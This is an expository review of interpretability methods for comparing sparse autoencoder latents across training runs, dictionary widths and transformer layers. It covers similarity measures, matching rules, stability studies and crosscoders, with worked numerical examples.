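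- Activation similarity also takes account of strength. For activations a and a′, it is mean(a × a′) / √(mean(a²) × mean(a′²)). It is 0 if the latents are never on together and 1 if their activations are always proportional.
- Causal similarity compares effects. Researchers ablate each latent separately, record how the model's output changes on each token, and apply the same formula to the two sets of changes.

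Region overlap, activation similarity and causal similarity all depend on the text researchers measure them on. Two latents with different hyperplanes have a region overlap of 1 if no token in the data falls between the hyperplanes. Activation similarity differs from a correlation because it doesn't subtract the means. Two unrelated latents that are each on for half of all tokens, always at the same strength, have an activation similarity of 0.5. If each is on for 1% of tokens, the figure is 0.01, so the difference matters mainly for dense latents.

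*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that decoder cosine and activation similarity can vary independently, even if both dictionaries reconstruct every vector perfectly, and gives small examples of both extremes.

Suppose every activation vector has the form (s, t), where s lies between 0 and 1 and t is either 1 or −1. A ReLU latent with the encoder row (1, 1) and a bias of −1 has the activation s when t = 1 and is off when t = −1. A latent with the row (1, −1) and the same bias does the reverse. If both have the decoder direction (1, 0), and two further latents reconstruct t, the dictionary reconstructs every vector exactly. If two training runs both produce this dictionary, the (1, 1) latent from one run and the (1, −1) latent from the other have a decoder cosine of 1, but their activation similarity is 0 because they are never on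 together.

For the opposite extreme, suppose every vector has the form (s, s), and each dictionary has one latent with decoder direction (1, 0) and one with (0, 1). All four latents have activation s. The (1, 0) latent from one dictionary and the (0, 1) latent from the other have a decoder cosine of 0 and an activation similarity of 1.

Training discourages such arrangements because one latent could replace the pair in either example, and in the second it would lower the total activation from 2s to 1.41s. Real latents should therefore be much less extreme, but the examples show that a high score on one measure doesn't guarantee a high score on another.

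If the model's output were a linear function of the activation vector, causal similarity would equal the activation similarity times the cosine between the two decoder directions after the linear map, so it could never exceed the activation similarity. The map could send two orthogonal directions to the same change in output, so a decoder cosine of 0 doesn't rule out identical effects. For a real transformer, the formula holds only approximately, and only for small ablations.

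### Matching rules

The simplest matching rule, nearest neighbour, pairs each latent in dictionary A with the latent in dictionary B that has the highest decoder cosine similarity to it. The latent in A counts as matched if that similarity reaches a threshold, usually 0.7. Several latents in A can have the same partner in B.

One-to-one assignment gives every latent a partner of its own. The Hungarian algorithm finds the assignment with the highest total similarity without trying every possibility. Suppose the cosines are as follows:

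| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

B1 is the nearest neighbour of both A1 and A2, and both pairs pass the threshold. In a one-to-one assignment, pairing A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 gives a total of 0.90 + 0.10 = 1.00, while pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 0.30 + 0.85 = 1.15. The algorithm chooses the higher total, so A1 gets a partner with a cosine of 0.30 and counts as unmatched.

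Suvorikova and colleagues use optimal transport, which allows partial matches. It works in four steps:

1. Compute each latent's energy, which is its mean squared activation on some chosen text, and scale the energies so that they add up to 1 in each dictionary.
2. Set the cost of each pair of latents to 2 × (1 − activation similarity). The cost is 0 for a perfect match and 2 for latents that are never on together.
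3. Find the cheapest way to move the energy of A's latents to B's latents, so that every latent in A sends out all its energy and every latent in B receives exactly its own amount. A small extra penalty on concentrated plans makes the best plan unique and easy to compute.
4. Read off the share of each latent's energy that goes to each partner.

In one comparison on TinyStories-1M, a very small language model, two latents from different runs both responded most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". The plan moved 98.75% of the first latent's energy to the second, but that energy made up only 54.76% of what the second received, an asymmetry that a yes-or-no match would not show.

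### One latent split into four

The rules differ most when one dictionary splits a latent that the other keeps whole. Suppose dictionary A has a broad latent with activation z and a mean squared activation of 1. Dictionary B has four latents with the same decoder direction. Each activates with value z on its own set of tokens and is zero elsewhere, and each has a mean squared activation of 1/4.

For the broad latent and any one part, mean(a × a′) is ¼, because the product is z² on that part's tokens and zero elsewhere. The activation similarity is therefore

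¼ / √(1 × ¼) = 0.5

The broad latent has a decoder cosine of 1 with each of its four parts, so nearest-neighbour matching by decoder cosine matches all five latents. One-to-one assignment can match the broad latent with only one part, so the other three must be matched with other latents. A threshold of 0.7 on activation similarity leaves all five unmatched. Transport gives the most informative result, sending a quarter of the broad latent's energy to each part. This split is exact only for these five latents alone, because in a full dictionary transport can also assign some of that energy to other latents.

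### Training with different seeds

Researchers measure how much two runs have in common by changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They ran the one-to-one assignment twice, once with encoder rows and once with decoder directions, and called a latent shared if it had the same partner both times and both cosines were at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents met these criteria. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, 30% did.

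The share of latents without a counterpart falls slowly as more SAEs are trained. With nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as a latent for definite articles and other words common in formal and legal language, whose description scored 0.91 although its cosine with its assigned partner was 0.27. A single run can therefore miss latents that people would find meaningful.

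Later experiments used the residual stream. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a decoder direction whose cosine similarity with the latent's own was at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of runs. About 52% of the latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

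Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three TopK SAEs on Pythia-70m and called a latent stable if it had a match in both other runs. To check whether matches could arise by chance, they rotated one dictionary at random, which keeps the angles within it but breaks any link to the other dictionary. No latent then reached the threshold for a match. In the original dictionaries, matched latents activated on much the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best candidates. Decoder cosine was therefore a good guide to activations in these SAEs, although the two can differ greatly in theory.

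| Experiment | Model and layer | Latents | Matching rule, threshold 0.7 | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, sixth MLP | 32,768 | one-to-one, encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, an MLP | 131,000 | one-to-one, encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream, layer 7 | 16,384 | nearest decoder direction | 75% per run, 52% in nearly all runs |
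| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70m, residual stream, layer 3 | 8,192 | nearest decoder direction, in both other runs | 64% |

These shares are not directly comparable because they use different matching criteria. Requiring a match in nearly every run lowers the GPT-2 figure from 75% to 52% for the same SAEs. One-to-one assignment matters little in practice. Gerasimov and colleagues found that it selected almost the same latents as nearest-neighbour matching, and Paulo and Belrose found the same for their share. But Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder rows to agree, which can only lower the count.

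The SAEs differ too. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, wider dictionaries and higher values of k reduced the shared fraction, and longer training raised it. The width of the Llama dictionaries may therefore explain part of their low score. Lim and colleagues' figure of 64% is for k = 64, and it fell to 56% at k = 128 and 3% at k = 256. At k = 256, 21% of the latents activated often enough to study, and 16% of those were stable. Dead latents therefore explain some but not all of the drop.

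### The amount of data

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens, keeping the number of training steps the same. For BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, 2% of latents had a strict one-to-one match in the reference SAE when the sample was 5 million tokens, and 29% did when it was 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference SAE's at 25 million tokens. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that individual latents would stay the same with more data.

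They also prove that an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data will eventually learn the same latents as one trained on all of it, if four conditions hold. Both runs must have the same objective, the samples must represent the data well enough, training must find the best solution, and that solution must be unique apart from the order of the latents. More data directly helps only with making the samples representative.

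Gerasimov and colleagues extended the training of their GPT-2 SAEs from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. For these SAEs, undertraining therefore explains some but not all of the disagreement between runs.

### Which latents reappear

Common latents reappear between training runs more reliably than rare ones. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) matched TopK latents one-to-one between runs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. The average cosine similarity of matched pairs was 0.51 for the rarest group, which activated at most 2.4 times per million tokens, and 0.96 for the most common.

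The unstable latents in GPT-2 were rarer than the stable ones and more often responded to the surface form of the text. The automatic descriptions of 39% of unstable latents contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that setting four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to zero did much less harm to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions.

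Even unstable latents have some structure in common across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues fitted a subspace to the decoder directions of all the unstable latents in one run. That subspace fitted the unstable latents of other runs about as well, although few of the individual directions reappeared. This suggests that the runs cover the same region of activation space but divide it differently.

The researchers reproduced the effect with 100 artificial features in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 features in almost every run, but the latents for the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. Twenty directions in a plane are highly redundant, so different sets of latents can describe the same data about equally well.

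The subspaces in GPT-2 are much less confined than that plane. The unstable directions had an effective rank (roughly, the number of dimensions they fill) of 59–65% of the stream's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. A subspace with 60% of the dimensions would contain about 60% of a random vector's squared length, so agreement on the subspace constrains the latents only loosely. Gerasimov and colleagues also acknowledge that the mechanism may not explain every unstable latent.

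Lim and colleagues found that latents were more likely to reappear in another run if their ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary had similar decoder directions. This is hard to reconcile with the account above. They had expected isolated latents to be the most stable, because every run should be forced to find them, while a crowded region would leave room for different choices. In a random pair of one stable and one unstable latent, the stable one has the more crowded neighbourhood 82% of the time, but is the more frequently active only 61% of the time.

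The researchers suggest that crowded regions may contain important concepts that every run represents in detail. Latents in crowded regions could have produced the same pattern by matching arbitrary neighbours, but the activation check makes this unlikely, because matched latents agreed most closely in the most crowded regions. Nobody has reconciled this result with the one about subspaces. The two experiments used different models and measured different properties, so both results may be right.

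### Massive activations

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the latents that matter most to a model are often less reproducible than latents picked at random. They trained TopK SAEs on the middle layers of ten models and ranked the latents by how much setting each one to zero worsened the model's predictions. They matched latents between runs by nearest decoder direction, with a threshold of 0.7. In five of the models, an average of 43 to 48 of the top 50 latents had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random latents.

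The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values that some models produce in a few coordinates of the residual stream on certain tokens. Because of them, a single direction accounted for 70–99.9% of the variance in these layers. An SAE can reconstruct this direction in many ways. Let v be a unit vector along the dominant direction and u any unit vector perpendicular to it. A single latent along v can represent 10v with an activation of 10. Two latents with the decoder directions 0.5v + 0.87u and 0.5v − 0.87u can also represent 10v if each has an activation of 10, because the parts along u cancel.

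TopK limits the number of active latents but not their strength, so it does not favor the single latent as long as there are latents to spare. The vector u can point in any direction perpendicular to v, and its direction varies between runs. The resulting latents also look more important than they are, because removing one leaves the other's part along u uncancelled, which pushes the vector in an irrelevant direction. In the four models Delisle and Tan tested, removing only the parts perpendicular to v reproduced 88–100% of the damage.

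An L1 penalty favours the single latent because its activation is 10, while the pair's activations sum to 20. Adding a small L1 penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2 raised the share of matched latents among the top 50 from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards also raised the share, to 73–99.5% in the affected models.

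Neither remedy accounts for the ordinary differences between runs. The latents that jointly reconstruct the dominant direction make up only about 1% of a dictionary, and the share of all latents with a match stayed between 44% and 68% across the models. Because the latents that reconstruct this direction are so few, random samples of unstable latents would contain few from the very top of the ranking, which also explains how Gerasimov and colleagues could find that unstable latents mattered less.

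The effect depends on the model. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, where the dominant direction was weaker, 87% and 92% of the top 50 latents had a match. Researchers who choose latents by the size of their ablation effect, as is common when tracing how a model computes something, should therefore check for a dominant direction first.

### Whether matched latents have the same effect

Two latents with matching directions may not be interchangeable in an intervention. Li (2026) tested this in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, using ReLU SAEs on the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li matched latents one-to-one by decoder cosine, ablated a latent and its partner separately, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most 25% of the squared size of the change from ablating the first latent.

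Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and width. No pair passed when Li shuffled the partners or matched latents to an SAE with random decoder directions. The matches are therefore informative about effects, but in some settings most matched pairs aren't interchangeable.

Li also measured how closely the two latents' contributions agree at the layer itself. For a decoder cosine c, an activation similarity ρ and a ratio r between the overall sizes of the activations, the relative error is

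1 + r² − 2rcρ

The error is lowest when r = cρ, where it equals 1 − (cρ)². An error of 25% or less therefore requires cρ to be at least 0.87. A pair that just reaches the usual decoder threshold of 0.7 has an error of at least 51%, even if the two latents are always on together. For the broad latent and one of its four parts, c is 1 and both ρ and r are 0.5, so the error is 75% of the energy.

In each setting, whether this error was below 25% correctly predicted the result of the output test for at least 98.7% of the matched pairs. The error can therefore be used to screen matches without running the later layers. Li's experiments used image models, so the pass rates may not apply to language models. The formula does apply to them, and it shows that a "shared" latent at a threshold of 0.7 can match its counterpart rather loosely.

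### Different types of SAE

Gerasimov and colleagues compared types of SAE on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. HierarchicalTopK, in the table below, trains one dictionary to work at several values of k.

| Type | Average active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
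| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |

In this table, the SAE types with better reconstruction are less stable, but reconstruction doesn't fully explain the differences in stability. A JumpReLU SAE with 93 active latents and a TopK SAE with 80 both explained 0.902 of the variance, yet 60% of the JumpReLU latents were stable, compared with 50% of the TopK latents. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between runs for ReLU and Gated SAEs, which use an L1 penalty, than for TopK. This may be because, as with massive activations, an L1 penalty favours the combination of latents with the smallest total activation when several give the same reconstruction.

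Song and colleagues found the opposite ranking on Pythia-160M, where TopK and BatchTopK were the most consistent. Their score pairs the latents of two dictionaries one-to-one and averages the absolute cosine similarity between paired decoder directions. TopK scored about 0.80. The average includes every latent, so the many latents in their ReLU SAE that almost never activated lowered its score. Gerasimov and colleagues trained with an extra loss that revives dead latents, which may have prevented this problem in their ReLU SAEs. The ranking of SAE types therefore depends on the training recipe and the score, and a claim that one type is more stable should specify both.

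### Dictionaries of different width

Some researchers hope that SAEs will find canonical units, a unique and complete set of latents that can't be broken down further. Patrick Leask and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) by matching latents between dictionaries of different widths. Gerasimov and colleagues summarize the paper as finding that latents vary with dictionary size and that latents from different dictionaries can be merged into one. Paulo and Belrose add that a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, could decompose individual latents into more specific ones. If so, a larger dictionary doesn't simply complete a smaller one, and the latents in either can be broken down further.

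Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, accept that latents vary with dictionary width but think indivisible features may still underlie them. They prove that if every vector is a sparse sum of such features, then under suitable conditions, including the right sparsity, wider dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common. Many latents in a small dictionary should therefore persist in every larger one.

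They tested this on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the latents in dictionaries with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text had less in common, with pairs sharing 26–59% of their latents. The theory also predicts that a general latent that disappears when it splits will return in a much wider dictionary, and they found examples of this.

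*Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (Varadi, Marosi and Antal, 2025) reports similar evidence from a small transformer for molecules. It compares ReLU SAEs with 2,048 and 8,192 latents. In early layers, the average cosine similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary was above 0.92, but deeper layers had fewer close matches.

These results are compatible with Leask and colleagues' findings. A dictionary can keep most of its latents as it grows while others split or merge, and the 30% of latents that lacked a match in at least one larger dictionary could have done so. The theory also helps explain why wider dictionaries have a lower share of matches between seeds. If the extra latents mostly represent rarer features, they are also the ones that runs learn least reliably. However, results from embedding models and a molecular transformer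 are not direct evidence about a language model's residual stream.

### Why runs disagree

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide activation space rather than a list of the features the model uses. The latents are not entirely arbitrary, however, since half of them returned in nearly every one of 96 runs on GPT-2. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 model with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although the latents could still score well on automated interpretation. Measuring stability therefore reveals a difference between trained and random models that automated interpretation can miss.

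Bhalla and colleagues suggest that runs may differ because several descriptions are equally valid. For example, two runs can place their latents at different points on the circle of weekdays and both cover it. We would then expect two dictionaries to agree better on the whole curve than on individual latents. Bhalla and colleagues don't demonstrate this explanation by comparing seeds. The shared subspaces in GPT-2 are the closest evidence, but they are much larger than a single curve. The clearest case of several equally good descriptions is the dominant direction, where we can write down the alternatives and an L1 penalty removes most of the disagreement.

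Poor training also explains some of the differences between dictionaries. More data increases the number of matches, and some dictionaries contain many dead latents. The number of latents may also be wrong. Song and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on artificial data with 80 true features. With 160 latents, the best-matching latents had an average cosine of 0.95 with the true features, but the average between runs was only 0.77. The SAEs had found the features, but their surplus latents differed from run to run. With 80 latents for 800 features, the averages were 0.75 and 0.60 respectively, because there were too few latents to represent all the features. A low score between runs can therefore mean that a dictionary is too wide or too narrow, and the score doesn't show which.

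### Consistency as a target

Song and colleagues want researchers to measure consistency between runs routinely and design SAEs to improve it. If latents change with every run, nobody can replicate a finding about a latent, and researchers have to label each new dictionary from scratch. Consistency matters more when an SAE's training data is private, because outsiders can't check a label against the data. Song and colleagues also found that matched latents with similar decoder directions had similar meanings. A language model rated the similarity of their descriptions at 8.3 out of 10 when the cosine between their decoder directions was above 0.58, and at 1.7 when it was below about 0.11.

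They support their optimism with a theorem from dictionary learning. Suppose two dictionaries reconstruct the same vectors exactly, using at most k latents for each vector, and different codes with at most k latents always give different vectors. If there are enough vectors, the dictionaries must be the same apart from order and scale. These conditions are far from those in practice. The theorem requires k times the square of the number of ways to choose k latents. For 16,384 latents and k = 50, that is about 2^977 vectors, whereas a corpus of 10 trillion tokens provides about 2^43. Fewer might be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

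Song and colleagues' proof that codes are unique also assumes an encoder that recovers every code exactly. The argument behind O'Neill and colleagues' theorem rules out such an encoder when there are more latents than dimensions. This argument also applies to TopK, because the activation of one latent must not change when another feature becomes active. Song and colleagues' theorem therefore gives reason to think that sparsity can make a dictionary unique, but it does not guarantee that trained TopK SAEs will agree.

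Some researchers object that a useful decomposition needn't be unique, and that demanding stability could hold back exploratory work. Song and colleagues accept single runs for exploration but want evidence of stability for claims about causes or safety. This seems reasonable. Researchers can test a hypothesis on new data whichever run suggested it, but if a latent appears in only one run out of ten, they need other evidence to claim that the model represents the concept as a separate unit.

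Consistency would be a poor target on its own, because two runs can have the same flaw. An SAE with frozen random decoder directions would score perfectly on consistency if every run used the same seed. Absorption may also recur across runs if it reduces the training loss each time. Researchers would therefore need to vary the seed and report consistency together with tests of what the latents detect and do.

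Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several runs, built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often, and trained it briefly. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. To predict which latents are stable from a single run, Lim and colleagues combined crowding with five other statistics from the dictionary. The combined score ranked a random stable latent above a random unstable one 87% of the time. A predictor fitted on Pythia-70m worked almost as well on two larger Pythia models, but on GPT-2 it did worse than chance unless the statistics were rescaled first.

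## Comparing latents across layers

Transformer blocks only add to the residual stream, so if block 5 writes two units along a direction d, those units are still there after block 6 unless block 6 also writes along d. Decoder directions from different layers therefore lie in the same space, and we can compare them without converting coordinates between layers.

However, a direction can change meaning between layers, because a block can read information from one direction, subtract it, and write it back along another. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) warn in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* that the organisation of the stream might change in this way over several layers.

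### Norms, offsets and thresholds

The position of a latent's activation region may also no longer suit the data one layer later. Latent 1 of the three-latent example is on when x₁ > 1, so it is off for the vector (0.8, 0), where its pre-activation is −0.2. If the next block scales the vector by 1.5 to (1.2, 0), the same latent is on with a pre-activation of 0.2. The next layer's latent needs its boundary at x₁ = 1.5 to divide the longer vectors in the same way.

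In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) found that the average JumpReLU threshold in Gemma 2 SAEs grows with the length of the stream's vectors. But a feature doesn't have to grow with the rest of the vector. Suppose a block leaves a feature at strength 1.2 and lengthens the vector only in other directions. If the next SAE has a higher threshold, 1.5, to suit the longer vectors, the latent turns off although the feature is as strong as before.

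A block may also add the same offset to every token. An offset of (0.5, 0) moves (0.8, 0) to (1.3, 0) and turns latent 1 on. Moving the next SAE's centre by the same amount corrects for this and again puts the boundary at 1.5.

Two SAEs can have different thresholds even if the stream doesn't change between their layers, because researchers train them separately. In the Gemma 2 2B dictionaries that Balagansky and colleagues used, the average number of active latents is 141 at layer 2, 59 at layer 3, 125 at layer 4 and 68 at layer 5. The drop from 141 to 59 alone means that many latents must turn off between layers 2 and 3.

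All these changes can leave the encoder row and decoder direction exactly parallel to those at the previous layer, so a cosine of 1 between layers doesn't show that two latents activate on the same tokens.

### Matching by activation

Balcells and colleagues ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 Small and its SAEs, which have 24,576 latents at each of 12 layers, and computed four statistics from the activations of every pair of latents in adjacent layers. One was the ordinary correlation, which does not depend on the scale of either latent's activations. They also tried the cosine similarity of decoder vectors but dropped it after unpromising early results.

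A latent counted as "passed through" if its correlation with some latent in the next layer was at least 0.95. One chain of latents for the word "panic" ran through six layers, with a correlation of at least 0.96 at every step. Their automatic labels ranged from "instances of the word 'panic'" to words for "a sense of urgency or crisis". Researchers can find bad labels by looking for latents whose activations are nearly identical but whose labels are inconsistent.

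By this standard, more than half of the latents appeared or disappeared at each layer, and the share rose to 80% in later layers. The standard is strict, so the broad latent that split into four in the previous section, for example, would count as one disappearance and four appearances.

Balcells and colleagues also checked whether the next SAE had failed to represent the missing latents. If it had, the latents' directions should show up in its reconstruction error, but the researchers found no sign of this. They suggest that the latents may have split or merged, in which case the next SAE could still be reconstructing the same directions with different latents.

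Two further statistics measure how often one latent is on when the other is. Some latents combined in ways that resemble logic gates. A layer-2 latent for Estonia was almost never on unless two layer-1 latents were on, one for the Baltic region and one for certain place names. Other latents became more specialised in later layers. A layer-2 latent responded to "evidence" in law, economics and science, while a related layer-4 latent responded mainly to evidence in court.

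### Matching by decoder direction

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, match latents using only the SAEs' weights. For each latent in the stream after a layer, they find the nearest decoder direction in the stream before that layer, in the MLP's output and in the attention layer's output. Several latents can share a match. The cosines suggest where the latent came from:

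| Nearest match in the previous stream | Nearest match in the MLP or attention output | Suggested origin |
|---|---|---|
| close | distant | carried over |
| close | close | carried over and processed |
| distant | close | new at this layer |
| distant | distant | unexplained |

The vectors of two latents must lie in the same space to be compared. Google's attention SAEs for Gemma 2 2B were trained on 2,048-dimensional vectors taken before the attention layer's last projection, while the residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. Laptev and colleagues therefore had to train their own attention SAEs.

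The matches were tested by removing a matched predecessor's contribution and checking whether the later latent turned off. Removing the nearest match turned it off much more often than removing a random one of the five nearest. However, some of this effect follows from the residual connection. If a predecessor has activation a and decoder direction d, removing it subtracts the vector ad from the stream. Unless the block compensates, the pre-activation of a later latent with encoder row w changes by −a(w · d). The later latent can therefore turn off even if the block does nothing with the feature.

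Matching latents across layers also helped with steering. Laptev and colleagues gave Gemma a prompt about the biggest problem in theoretical physics and tried to stop it from writing about physics. Suppressing matched latents across several layers worked better than suppressing only the initial set. When they promoted a topic instead, steering at many layers strengthened the topic but could make the text less coherent.

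Decoder cosine misses many connections in which a latent depends on a combination of earlier ones. Suppose a latent turns on when the strengths of four features with orthogonal directions add up to more than 3.5, and its decoder direction is their normalised sum. If the stream already contains three of them at strength 1 and the MLP adds the fourth, the latent turns on. Yet each of the four directions, including the one the MLP added, has a cosine of only 0.5 with the latent's decoder direction.

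Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, looked for combinations of two source latents and a target latent between layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M. One source was in the earlier stream, the other was in the MLP's output, and the target was in the later stream. They removed the MLP latent's contribution on tokens where both sources were active, and called the effect strong if the target changed by at least two of its standard deviations. Of 262,735 candidate combinations, 38,125 had strong effects. In 88% of these, neither source had a decoder cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the target.

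When the MLP latent and the target had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, 70% of candidates had strong effects, compared with 14.5% overall. However, in a partial check on Gemma-3-4B, cosine similarity missed 54% of the strong effects.

The test may count weak connections as "strong". If the standard deviation includes tokens on which a latent is off, it is very small for a rare latent. For example, a latent that is on for one token in a thousand, always at strength 1, has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so a 6% change in its activation would pass the test. The same MLP latent and target can also appear in several candidates with different stream latents, so the 88% is a share of combinations. The share of distinct connections that cosine misses could be different.

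### Folding thresholds into the weights

Balagansky and colleagues match the latents of two layers one-to-one, and include the JumpReLU thresholds in the comparison. For a latent with encoder row w, bias b, threshold θ and decoder direction d, they make these replacements:

w → w/θ,  b → b/θ,  θ → 1,  d → θd

The activation is now θ times smaller and the decoder vector θ times longer, so the latent's boundary and its contribution to the reconstruction don't change. The algorithm then finds the assignment with the smallest total squared distance between matched weights. Using only the decoder worked about as well as using all the weights, but using only the encoder worked badly. One possible reason is that an encoder row tilts away from neighbouring features, which differ between dictionaries.

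A small example shows what folding changes. Suppose two latents at each layer have these thresholds and decoder cosines:

| | B1, θ = 3 | B2, θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A1, θ = 3 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| A2, θ = 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Without folding, the best assignment pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total cosine of 1.6 against 1.5. With folding, the algorithm in effect multiplies each cosine by the two thresholds before adding. The best assignment then pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, for a total of 8.1 + 0.6 = 8.7 against 2.4 + 2.4 = 4.8.

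For decoder weights, folding can change the matches only through differences between thresholds within a layer. If every threshold at the later layer were 1.5 times higher, both totals would be too, and the choice would stay the same. Balagansky and colleagues say instead that folding helps because it accounts for the growth in vector length.

Folding improved the matches. Matched latents were active together more often, and a language model more often judged their descriptions to be alike. Balagansky and colleagues also report a lower squared distance between folded weights, but this was guaranteed because folded matching minimises that distance.

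They then used the matches to skip a layer. They encoded the stream at one layer, reordered the activations according to the matches, and decoded them with the next layer's SAE. From layer 10 onwards, this did little harm to the model's predictions. However, skipping the layer and decoding with the original layer's own SAE worked equally well there, and better in earlier layers. So matched decoder directions are close substitutes in later layers, but the matching doesn't help predict the next layer's vector.

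### One dictionary for every layer

Matching is unnecessary if one dictionary covers all the layers. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) trains a single SAE on vectors from every layer of the residual stream. The encoder takes one vector at a time, so a token has a separate list of active latents at each layer. Each latent has the same encoder row and decoder direction at every layer.

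It also has the same threshold throughout, which brings back the problem with latent 1. The latent is off for (0.8, 0) at one layer and on for (1.2, 0) at the next, although only the vector's length has changed. Rescaling each layer's vectors to a common average length would fix this case. But if a feature stays at strength 1.2 while the vectors around it become 1.5 times as long, rescaling reduces the feature to 0.8 and the latent turns off. With a shared threshold, no single scale for each layer suits both cases.

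Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic proposed another design in 2024, called a crosscoder. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as a variant of the SAE for studying features that layers share. It takes a token's vectors from several layers together and computes one activation per latent. In its basic form, with x(ℓ) for the vector at layer ℓ:

zᵢ = Σ_ℓ wᵢ(ℓ) · x(ℓ) + bᵢ

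aᵢ = max(0, zᵢ)

x̂(ℓ) = c(ℓ) + Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ(ℓ)

Each latent has a separate encoder row and decoder direction for every layer. The training loss adds up the reconstruction errors at all layers and penalises each activation in proportion to the summed lengths of the latent's decoder directions. A latent shared by two layers therefore has the same penalty as two separate latents with the same contributions, but uses only one dictionary entry.

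The crosscoder can handle growth, offsets and changes of direction between layers. If a feature has strength 0.8 at one layer and 1.2 at the next, decoder directions of (1, 0) and (1.5, 0) reconstruct both from a single activation of 0.8. The vectors c(ℓ) absorb the offsets. The lengths of the decoder directions show where a latent contributes. A latent with nearly zero length up to layer 4 and a clearly nonzero length from layer 5 on probably represents a feature that appears at layer 5.

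Suvorikova and colleagues write that crosscoders avoid the need to match latents across layers by learning the layers' dictionaries jointly. But this fixes the ratio between a latent's contributions at different layers, so the ratio is the same on every token. Suppose a latent's decoder directions have norms 1 and 1.5 at two layers, which fits a feature that grows by half between them. If the feature instead stays at 0.8 on another token, the best activation is about 0.62, even without a sparsity penalty. The crosscoder then reconstructs the feature as 0.62 at the first layer and 0.92 at the second, instead of 0.8 at both.

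A crosscoder latent is active on a half-space of the layers' combined activation space, which has 9,216 dimensions for 12 layers of 768 dimensions each. Within a single layer, the boundary has a fixed orientation, but its position depends on the token's vectors at the other layers. A latent that contributes to the reconstruction at layer 3 can therefore be active because of something the model computes only at layer 8. Crosscoders are useful for listing what layers have in common, but a latent's activation doesn't show what the model had already computed at an early layer.

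### Where latents appear and disappear

Latents change most at the start of the network. Cho and colleagues counted latents in adjacent layers as matching if their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.3, a very low threshold. In GPT-2 Small, 87% of layer-0 latents had no match at layer 1, but only 16% of layer-1 latents had none at layer 2. In Gemma-2-2B, the corresponding figures were 83% and 52%, and the share without a match fell below 5% in later layers.

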